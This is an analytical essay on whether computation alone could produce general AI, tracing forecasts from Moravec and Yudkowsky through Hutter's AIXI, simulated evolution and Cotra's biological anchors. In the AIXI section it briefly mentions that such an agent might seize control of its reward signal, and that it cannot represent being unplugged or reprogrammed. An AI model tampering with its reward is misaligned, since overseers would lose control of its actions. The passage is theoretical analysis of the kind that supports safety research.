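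Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, asked in the comments how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power with AGI in mind, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. Agreement among a few like-minded people is weak evidence for a 90% range, but Legg was right that machine learning would advance without an explanation of the cortex.

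Hugo de Garis, who built hardware for artificial neural networks in Japan in the 1990s, wanted machines to do much more of the searching. His CAM-Brain project used special electronics to evolve small neural networks at high speed. He hoped to combine them into an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He argued that evolution lets engineers build systems too complicated for them to understand. But people still had to choose a task for each small network, decide how to score it and connect the networks into a whole. The project ended without a working artificial brain.

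### Understanding as the main obstacle

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, thought a mind might need little memory. In a 1994 article for *Scientific American*, he cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer's finding that people learn and remember no more than about two bits per second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would acquire about 3 billion bits, or 400 megabytes, which would fit on a compact disc. Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory was about 250,000 times as large. If Minsky's figure was even roughly right, a lack of storage was not holding AI back in 1994. But the figure covers only what people can show they remember, and it does not measure how fast a machine must compute.

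Goertzel (2007) made the case for understanding cognition most directly in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, written after he gave a talk at Google that year. Some people he knew suspected the company of secretly building an AGI, since it had plenty of computers, money and AI PhDs. Goertzel doubted it. He called AGI "a deep conceptual problem" that had more to do with understanding cognition than with excellent programming and large amounts of data. A friend who had interviewed at Google told him the company had enough money and engineers but too few thinkers.

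Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, joked about the rumor when he introduced the talk. He said Larry Page had asked him about strong AI, so he had entered "Human-level intelligence" in the company's planning software for 2030. Within an hour, somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

Goertzel would have liked Google's resources, but he thought his own small company had a better chance because it focused on the essence of the problem. He predicted that if Google ever had an AGI, it would have bought the system rather than built it. Google did buy Legg's company, DeepMind, in 2014. Goertzel was less accurate about which approach would work. Large companies later built the leading AI systems with the combination he distrusted, strong engineering and enormous amounts of data, though they also needed new ideas about neural networks.

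In a 2012 article on why AGI had not yet arrived, he did list weak computers as one reason, along with low funding and the difficulty of getting many different components to work together.

Yudkowsky made a forecast much like Moravec's in a 1996 essay, written when he was seventeen. He compared the growth of computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and estimated that computers would match the brain in 2021. By 2006 he was much more critical of such comparisons. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that futurists talk about hardware because it is easy to measure, while progress in understanding intelligence is hard to plot on a graph (Yudkowsky, 2006).

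He proposed replacing the idea of a minimum amount of hardware for AI with that of a minimum amount of understanding, which falls as hardware improves. At one extreme, natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error. At the other, a researcher with a very good theory might need only a modest computer. On this view, hardware can matter a great deal even though AGI doesn't arrive at any particular computing speed.

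Legg's two effects are one reason to expect this trade-off, but Yudkowsky drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI with methods that nobody understands well, and he saw no reason they would make it easier to build a safe one. Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable because better hardware would reduce the skill needed to build an AI and encourage brute-force methods. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, notes that he also saw benefits, since hardware gave people personal computers and the internet, which helped the community concerned about AI risk to form.

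Yudkowsky continued to stress software. In *New report* (2013), which introduces his long paper on how quickly AI might improve itself, he wrote that most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus* was "probably improved software". *Australopithecus* was an early human relative with a brain about a third the size of ours. If he was right, tripling the size of that brain without reorganizing it would have produced much less than a human mind. This is hard to test because nobody can separate the effects of brain size and organization in a fossil.

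### Who stated the sufficiency claim

The table compares these authors on what they expected computation to do and what else they relied on.

| Author | What more computation does | Where the software comes from | What else the author assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder | Matches the brain's raw power | Not mentioned | The brain is about a million times as powerful as a 1994 computer |
| Vinge | Makes AI possible and brings people and computers closer together | Trial and error, or people's own minds | Machines can think, and neurons are fairly simple |
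| Bostrom | Runs a brain-like network that learns | Neuroscience | The brain uses a few learning rules and a flexible cortex |
| Legg | Allows a wider search and less efficient programs | Machine learning, with hints from neuroscience | Researchers can recognize useful hints |
| De Garis | Evolves small neural networks | Artificial evolution, with tasks set by people | Many small networks can form a brain |
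| Goertzel | Runs a well-designed system | A theory of cognition | A small team can find that theory |
| Yudkowsky | Reduces the understanding that researchers need | Understanding, or brute force where it is lacking | Computation can partly replace understanding |

None of the other early proponents said outright that more computation alone would produce general AI. Eder came closest by leaving software out. The only person to say it outright was the reader of *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* who defended the inference from Moore's law to AI.

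That reader thought the algorithms already known would produce AGI on a large enough computer. Even in the worst case, where nobody ever improved on them, the reader argued, the computation they need would stay fixed while computers kept getting faster. The reader concluded that any consistent improvement in hardware, even if slower than exponential, would make AGI "just a matter of time".

The argument is valid if such an algorithm exists and computers can keep improving for as long as necessary. The second condition is harder to accept. Suppose the algorithm has to try every setting of 1,000 on-off switches, about 10³⁰¹ combinations. If computers started at one combination per second and doubled in speed every two years, they would need almost 2,000 years to become fast enough to finish in a reasonable time. Long before then, they would have to test more combinations per second than there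 are atoms in the visible universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

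## Methods that would work with unlimited computation

The reader's claim that AGI is "just a matter of time" requires a known algorithm that would become generally intelligent on a large enough computer. Marcus Hutter, then a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, described one in 2000. It weighs every possible program, so no physical computer can run it. Natural selection may be another such method, because it produced people without understanding anything. Simulating it would take an enormous but finite amount of computation.

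### Predicting with every program at once

Hutter built on the work of Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who in 1964 proposed a general way to predict how a sequence will continue. If the digits so far are 0101010101, Solomonoff's method considers every computer program whose output begins with those digits. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A program that prints 01 forever might be 20 bits long. A program that prints 01 five times and then only ones needs more instructions and might be 30 bits long, which makes its weight 1,024 times smaller. The method therefore gives a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

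In symbols, the total weight behind a sequence *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

and the probability that the next symbol is *a* equals M(*xa*) / M(*x*).

Solomonoff proved that these predictions become accurate whenever a computable rule, which may involve chance, generates the sequence. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. If that program has 1,000 bits, the expected total stays below about 350 however long the sequence continues. The method can predict badly early on, but nearly all its later predictions are close to the best possible. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a universal solution for every problem in which the predictor only watches.

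No computer can calculate M exactly. To add up the weights, it would have to determine which programs eventually print *x*, and some programs run for a very long time without printing anything. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general procedure can determine whether such a program ever will. A computer could run all the programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints *x*. The total would approach M, but nobody could tell how close it was.

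### From prediction to action

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, extended the method to an agent that acts. The later name for this agent is AIXI. In each cycle *k* it chooses an action *a*ₖ and receives an input *x*ₖ, which includes a reward *r*ₖ. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible by its last cycle, *m*. The programs, now called *q*, represent possible environments that take in actions and return inputs. AIXI chooses

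*a*ₖ = argmax(*a*ₖ) Σ(*x*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*x*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₘ in response to the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The square brackets contain the future rewards. Each earlier Σ sums over the possible next inputs, and each "max" assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest value.

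For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and only two programs fit everything it has seen. Both programs predict that the left button gives a reward of 1. The first is 20 bits long and predicts that the right button gives 0, while the second is 22 bits long and predicts that it gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, or 80% of the total. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because the right button gives only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. With ten presses remaining, it tries the right button first. If the button gives 3, AIXI keeps pressing it and gets 30 in total. If not, it switches to the left button and gets 9. The average total is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, compared with 10 for always pressing left. AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for exploring, because its formula already includes the value of what it would learn.

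Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also wrote that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is hard even to define those problems precisely. He offered AIXI as the missing definition, with every problem expressed as earning reward in an unknown environment. His observation counts against a simple version of the sufficiency claim, because even with an infinitely fast computer, someone first had to come up with that definition.

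### Fifty bytes and the whole universe

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*. Its candidate agents are programs of at most *l* bits, each run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. Because a program could be chosen for an inflated estimate, AIXI*tl* accepts only programs that it has proved never overestimate. It then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate. Hutter showed that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits, when agents are compared by these proven estimates.

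There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 400 bits, enough for fifty letters of plain text, there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ programs.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that everything in the visible universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is a constant of nature. The universe's matter has an energy of about ρ*c*² per unit of volume, where ρ is its density and *c* the speed of light. The visible volume is about (*cT*)³, where *T* is the universe's age. Multiplying the rate by *T*, and ignoring small factors, gives

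ρ*c*⁵*T*⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations.

*The Observer World* (2026) puts the total at 10¹²¹, which would allow programs about three bits longer.

Running every program of up to 50 bytes to choose a single action would therefore take longer than the universe has existed, even if each program ran for only one step. A program for general intelligence would surely be longer. Kurzweil estimated that the brain's design takes up a hundred million bytes, and the number of possible programs of that length has about 240 million digits. A program that learns could be much shorter, but even 1,000 bytes allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs. Legg wanted to narrow such a search with hints from neuroscience, which AIXI*tl* does not use.

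### Doubts about AIXI as a definition of intelligence

McCarthy thought that needing a great deal of computation showed a lack of understanding. AIXI is an odd model of intelligence by that standard, because it has unlimited time to compute. People and animals must decide quickly with small brains, and many researchers consider coping with such limits a large part of intelligence.

How sensibly AIXI behaves also depends on the programming language chosen to measure the length of programs. This choice matters less for Solomonoff's method, since new observations arrive whatever it predicts and gradually correct it. AIXI is an agent, so its mistaken beliefs can keep it from making the observations that would correct them. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that with an unsuitable language AIXI may, for example, consider it so likely that every action but one leads to disaster that it never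 tries the others. They also showed that every possible agent meets one of the standards by which Hutter had called AIXI optimal.

Another problem is that Hutter's model keeps the agent's memory separate from its environment. A real computer is part of the world it acts on, and someone can unplug it or change its programs. AIXI cannot properly represent this. It might also get its reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted.

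Despite these doubts, AIXI would probably perform extremely well at most tasks people can do if it had a sensible language, enough experience and a well-chosen reward. But the experience and the reward would have to come from something other than computation.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished Moravec's evolutionary argument of 1976, which relies on the skill of engineers, from one that relies on fast computers:

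1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Producing it was therefore not extremely hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution within a human timescale.
4. Running evolution on those computers will therefore produce systems with human-level intelligence.

The method would be a genetic algorithm. It tests a population of programs, copies the most successful ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations.

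To check the third step, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing all the animal brains in evolutionary history did. They left out bacteria and the evolution of cells, because a computer runs on electricity and does not need to evolve a metabolism. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes between about one operation per second, in models that treat groups of neurons as units, and about 10¹⁰ in very detailed models.

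Shulman and Bostrom estimated that fitting a billion years of this into one year of computing would take a machine running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The low figure seems to be a mistake, because running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster, at one operation per second each, requires 10³⁴. The difference matters because they also wrote that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. At their rate of a tenfold increase every 6.7 years, a century would have taken the fastest computer of the time from 10¹⁶ to about 10³¹ operations per second, which matches their low figure but is a thousand times less than the corrected one.

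A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected total is between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) explains that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines uses six biological comparisons. Her central estimate for evolution was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to the low end of this range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates multiply roughly the same amount of brain activity by roughly the same length of time.

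### Bodies and a world to live in

Both estimates include only the computation done by brains. A simulation would also have to compute the animals' bodies, food, predators and weather, which evolution had "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. If the artificial world took a thousand times as much computation as the brains in it, Cotra's figure would rise to 10⁴⁴.

Simulating nature exactly is infeasible, since applying Lloyd's formula to the mass of the Earth for a billion years gives about 10⁹² operations. Robots could use the real world instead, but each generation would have to live at normal speed. Shulman and Bostrom thought that repeating important developments this way might take millions of years.

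They considered such realism unnecessary. An artificial world designed to reward reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a savanna, and a short test might reveal an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. Evolution was also inefficient, because it did not select specifically for intelligence, it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and much of its selection came from contests between parasites and immune systems. Avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they knew of no way to narrow that range. They doubted that the reduction would be large enough for the argument to succeed.

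The likely reductions in computation come from good design, though. Nobody has worked out which simple world and which short tests would lead to general intelligence, and that is a software problem.

### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

The second step of the argument is that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, but the fact that it evolved is not enough to show this. Shulman and Bostrom asked readers to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had succeeded, and so would people on a planet where success was almost certain. Since everyone who can ask the question sees the same outcome, they cannot tell from that outcome alone how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

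This could greatly increase the computation needed. If a planet like Earth has a one-in-a-million chance of producing intelligence, programmers should expect to simulate about a million planets before one succeeds, which raises the requirement from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷. If the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no feasible amount of computation would be enough.

One reply relies on the self-indication assumption, the principle that people should favor theories that imply more observers like themselves. If easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers, the principle multiplies its odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which overwhelms almost any evidence from biology. But under the same principle, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many such observers must be certain that there are. Many people will reasonably hesitate to use this principle to settle a question about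 brains.

The more convincing reply relies on evidence that the selection effect cannot explain. People were bound to find that clever animals had evolved in their own lineage, but not that they had evolved in others. Moravec's octopuses and crows, as well as elephants, all became clever on branches separate from ours, so the path from simple nervous systems to animals like these probably did not require extraordinary luck.

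This does not cover the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited, or the last step to human-level intelligence, which no other living species has reached. That may be because the first species to reach it takes over the planet, or because the step is very unlikely. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a lucky step could stay hidden. Most of the brain might have improved through ordinary selection, while a crude mechanism did one job badly until a far better one appeared by chance.

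The timing of human evolution limits how many such steps there were. Suppose that Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and that people appeared with about 1.1 billion remaining. If intelligence requires *n* very unlikely steps in a row, the chance of completing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. Of the planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears as early as on Earth is therefore

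(4.4 / 5.5)^*n* = 0.8^*n*.

This is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and practically zero for a hundred. Evolution therefore can't have needed hundreds of lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one such step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But the formula stays the same however improbable a single step is.

Language models provide some evidence about that last step. They have acquired language, which no species other than ours has in a comparable form, without repeating evolution. They learned it from human writing, itself a product of evolved abilities, so their success isn't evidence of how hard it would be to start from nothing. But it suggests that a learning system doesn't need an extraordinarily rare mechanism to use language once it has examples.

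### Twenty years at the current rate

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The number of years needed to reach a target is then the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of 5. Starting from 10²⁷:

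| What the computation must cover | Total operations | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 |
| Cotra's estimate, with a world that takes 1,000 times as much computation as the brains | 10⁴⁴ | 24 |
| Cotra's estimate, if one planet in a million succeeds | 10⁴⁷ | 29 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |

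Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold, gives 18 to 23 years for Cotra's figure.

The growth is very unlikely to last the twenty years needed to close the gap. Part of it has come from training runs becoming about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible limit of about nine months around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth would be about 3.6-fold a year and the gap would take 25 years to close.

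Energy is a much more serious limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs somewhat more than a trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations would use over 100 million times as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Chips will become more efficient, but they would have to improve by about that factor to bring the job down to a year's worth of current world energy use.

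### How much this supports the sufficiency claim

AIXI is a strong argument for the sufficiency claim if the claim means that some amount of computation would be enough in principle. Anyone who accepts Hutter's definition, and can supply the reward and the experience, already has a complete method that can be written on one line. But AIXI needs infinite computation, and even its bounded version needs more than the universe could provide. AIXI therefore gives no reason to expect AGI from a computer a thousand or a trillion times faster than today's.

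Simulating evolution would reduce the computation required to an amount that people can at least imagine reaching, but only if intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve and somebody designs a suitable world and test. As in de Garis's project, fast hardware would not remove the need for that design work. If the test were easy to cheat, evolution would select for cheating rather than intelligence, however much computation was available.

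These figures also don't set a minimum. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its leading models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand trillion times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. Such models can already do a lot of skilled work because they learn from human writing and their training adjusts them in a useful direction instead of at random. How much more computation they would need to reach AGI, if that is all they need, depends on how such learning improves with scale. We can't determine this from AIXI or the history of life.

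## Forecasts that start from biological computation

In her 2020 report for her employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra used six comparisons, including evolution, to predict when AI would match people. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how fast a machine must be to run a mind. Cotra also asked how much computation training one would take, and when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her method as treating computation as a key bottleneck in AI progress.

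She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as capable as people. She released the report as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux".

### How much computation training would take

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's speed from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had just finished a long study of the subject. His range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which includes both Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. Scott Alexander's explanation of Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten (2022) gives the simplest way to calculate the middle of the range. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal per second, and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was probably enough to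 match the brain given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

Cotra raised the figure to 10¹⁶ because she assumed that engineers would use computation less efficiently than evolution. She based this partly on comparisons with animals. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft player used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander reasonably questioned this comparison, since it was unclear which abilities were being compared.

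A neural network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers), ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Cotra used scaling laws from earlier experiments to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a network. The estimate depends heavily on the horizon, the time a learner must wait to find out whether an action worked. The horizon is less than a second for a slot-machine player but may be ten years for the founder of a company. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years.

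| Basis of the estimate | Training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

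The lifetime figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only a little more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was far below human level. Children also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Cotra raised the median for this estimate to about 10²⁸ FLOP and still gave it little weight.

For the genome figure, she treated our DNA as a model with 750 million parameters and a long horizon, because natural selection can act on a genome only after it has produced an animal. The idea resembles Kurzweil's argument that the brain's design must be short. Alexander pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, so a genome's size is a poor guide to what it can build.

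### From computation to a date

The rest of the model turns these amounts into dates. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

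Take the medium-horizon estimate, with a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms too. The cost of training *t* years after 2020 is then

(10³³ × 2^(−*t*/2.5)) / (10¹⁷ × 2^(*t*/2.5)) = 10¹⁶ × 2^(−0.8*t*) dollars.

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 6 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
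| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $150 billion | $180 billion |

Somebody can first afford the training run just before 2040. The short-horizon estimate is a thousand times lower, but it only moves the date up to 2032 because all three trends compound.

Cotra used a wide range around each estimate. Her combined forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

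Alexander tested the model by changing several weights and trends at once, and the median moved only to about 2065. The shift was small partly because some changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so it is limited evidence that the forecast is robust.

### Where software enters the model

Unlike Kurzweil's 2045 calculation, Cotra's model includes software, because each of her estimates is for training a capable system with the methods of 2020. She pointed out that people with no idea what they were doing could in principle build such a system by rerunning evolution, or by using AIXI if they had infinite computation. She therefore treats anything researchers learn about intelligence after 2020 as a reduction in the computation required.

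This resembles Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that building AI requires less understanding as hardware improves. Cotra added a rate at which that understanding grows. She also distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make practically impossible training "broadly feasible", but she had a measured trend to extrapolate only for the steady improvements.

In one respect the model comes closer to the sufficiency claim than anything Moravec or Kurzweil published. If algorithms stopped improving in 2020, the training run in the worked example would still become affordable in about 2055, only fifteen years later than if they had kept improving, because hardware would keep getting cheaper and spending would rise to its limit of 1% of American GDP. This assumes that 2020 methods would work at a large enough scale, and Cotra put about 90% of the weight on that assumption. People would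 still have to adapt those methods and supply suitable training tasks.

A reviewer of the draft compared the framework to a climate model and argued that it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for instance, can enter a much higher computing requirement and a different rate of improvement. This flexibility is useful, but it means that people can accept the framework without accepting Cotra's dates.

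### Watts and FLOP

Yudkowsky answered in December 2021 with the imaginary dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His main objection was that knowing how much computation a brain does is almost no help in estimating how much an AGI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they will use computation in different ways too, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it. He thought the evolution estimate was no better, since researchers do not design things the way natural selection does.

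Alexander illustrated the problem with an imaginary Victorian who wants to predict space travel. The Moon travels through space, so the Victorian works out when ships will be as big as the Moon. With ships doubling in length every eighteen years, the answer is 2052.

The comparison with watts goes too far, I would say, if it means that one biological quantity is as uninformative as another.

Brains and neural networks both pass signals through huge numbers of adjustable connections, so they are more alike in how they compute than in how they get their energy. Current systems are also closer to the brain in the amount of computation they do than in the energy they use, although the difference in computation is still large. Over the 10⁹ seconds of Cotra's lifetime estimate, a brain uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the largest known, does about a thousand times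 as much computation as a brain does in that time and, at the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, uses tens of thousands of times as much energy.

In his second objection, Yudkowsky predicted that the builders of AGI would use an approach Cotra had not imagined, rather than a faster version of the one she had. He argued that if algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 should be able to reproduce any result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. This is very hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

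He thought new methods were more likely to hasten AGI than to delay it. He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. But two of Alexander's examples of the law, Moravec's 2010 and Kurzweil's 2023, are dates for hardware rather than AI.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had presented the estimates in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as different ways of approaching the question. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that Cotra's figures helped to set rough bounds on the date, and that she had not claimed anybody would build AGI by training a brain-sized network. If someone finds a better method first, AGI arrives earlier and the bound still holds. This argument answers much of the second objection, but only if the brute-force method would eventually work.

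Shulman, commenting on the dialogue, defended the attention to hardware. The computation available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few orders, so he thought computation was the biggest source of change. More computation also helped people find better software by letting them run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a constant number of researchers keeps discovering new algorithms, so slow growth in their number does not show that algorithms mattered less.

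Kosoy also asked whether Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 if it ran on a large enough computer. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range within which more computation helps, and that newer algorithms mainly extend that range. If Xu is right, hardware can account for most of the measured improvement even though progress would have stopped without the new algorithms.

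Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, tested this with chess programs. Modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer world championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software matters much more if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old programs barely improve however fast the computer is. The second comparison is more relevant to AGI because AGI requires performance that older methods have never reached.

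### The rate that Cotra got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, revisited the forecast. It used a 2025 review by John Crox, which checked the model's inputs against data from Epoch AI. The inputs implied that effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

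About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from software. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3 times a year. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition and lowered its rate because she expected progress on a broad task to be harder.

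In the worked example, changing only this rate moves the date from 2040 to 2030. Crox got 2030 as well when he put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which also accounts for AI speeding up research.

Alexander concluded that the structure of Cotra's forecast had held up but that one bad input had made its date wrong. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner but wrong, so far, about needing a new paradigm. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is roughly right, and that an evolution estimate made up mostly of nematodes should have made people suspicious of the rest. It also counts test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter replied that test-time compute soon becomes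 expensive and adds little compared with the growth in training.

Test-time compute changed how developers turn computation into results, and Cotra's model has no term for it. But developers added it to the same kind of neural network, so it is a much smaller change than the one Yudkowsky described. The corrected date of 2030 also supports the model less than Alexander suggests, because he could compare it only with other forecasts.

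### Cannell's rule

Jacob Cannell, another commenter on the dialogue, thought Cotra had spread her forecast over too many poorly grounded estimates. He argued that chips were approaching the physical limits of ordinary computing and that the brain was, at best, already at those limits. He concluded that hardware would match the brain soon, if it hadn't already, and that most of the remaining uncertainty was about software.

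Cannell made a stronger claim in his 2022 essay *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power*. He argued that, given a good enough architecture, the capability of a brain or an artificial network is proportional to its net training compute, the total computation it does while learning. He put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75%.

There is no agreed unit of general capability, so the easiest way to test the thesis is to check whether more training compute goes with more ability. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 16 billion in a person's, and it can live for decades. If each neuron does the same amount of computing, an adult whale has had more than twice as much training compute as a person of the same age. Cannell could answer that the whale's cortex has a worse architecture, or that the whale lacks hands and teachers. He may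 be right, but then the difference in ability comes from those things rather than from the amount of computation.

If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, a model trained with the newest methods could match a 2020 design that used about 700 times as much computation. Equal training compute would then not give equal capability in general, though it might among good enough architectures if the networks of 2020 were not yet good enough. The only proposed way to tell whether an architecture is good enough is to train it at a large scale and measure how well it performs.

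Meeting the condition therefore requires solving most of the software problem. The remaining claim is still substantial: once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with scale, they gain more by enlarging it than by designing a special part for each ability. Cannell himself wrote in his comment on the dialogue that important new algorithms tend to change how performance scales with computation.

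### The estimates in late 2026

If Epoch AI's rate applies to the whole period, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP with 2026 methods is equivalent to one of about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is close to Cotra's short-horizon estimate and about 1,400 times below her medium-horizon estimate. At the recent rate of growth, developers would reach the medium-horizon estimate in about three years.

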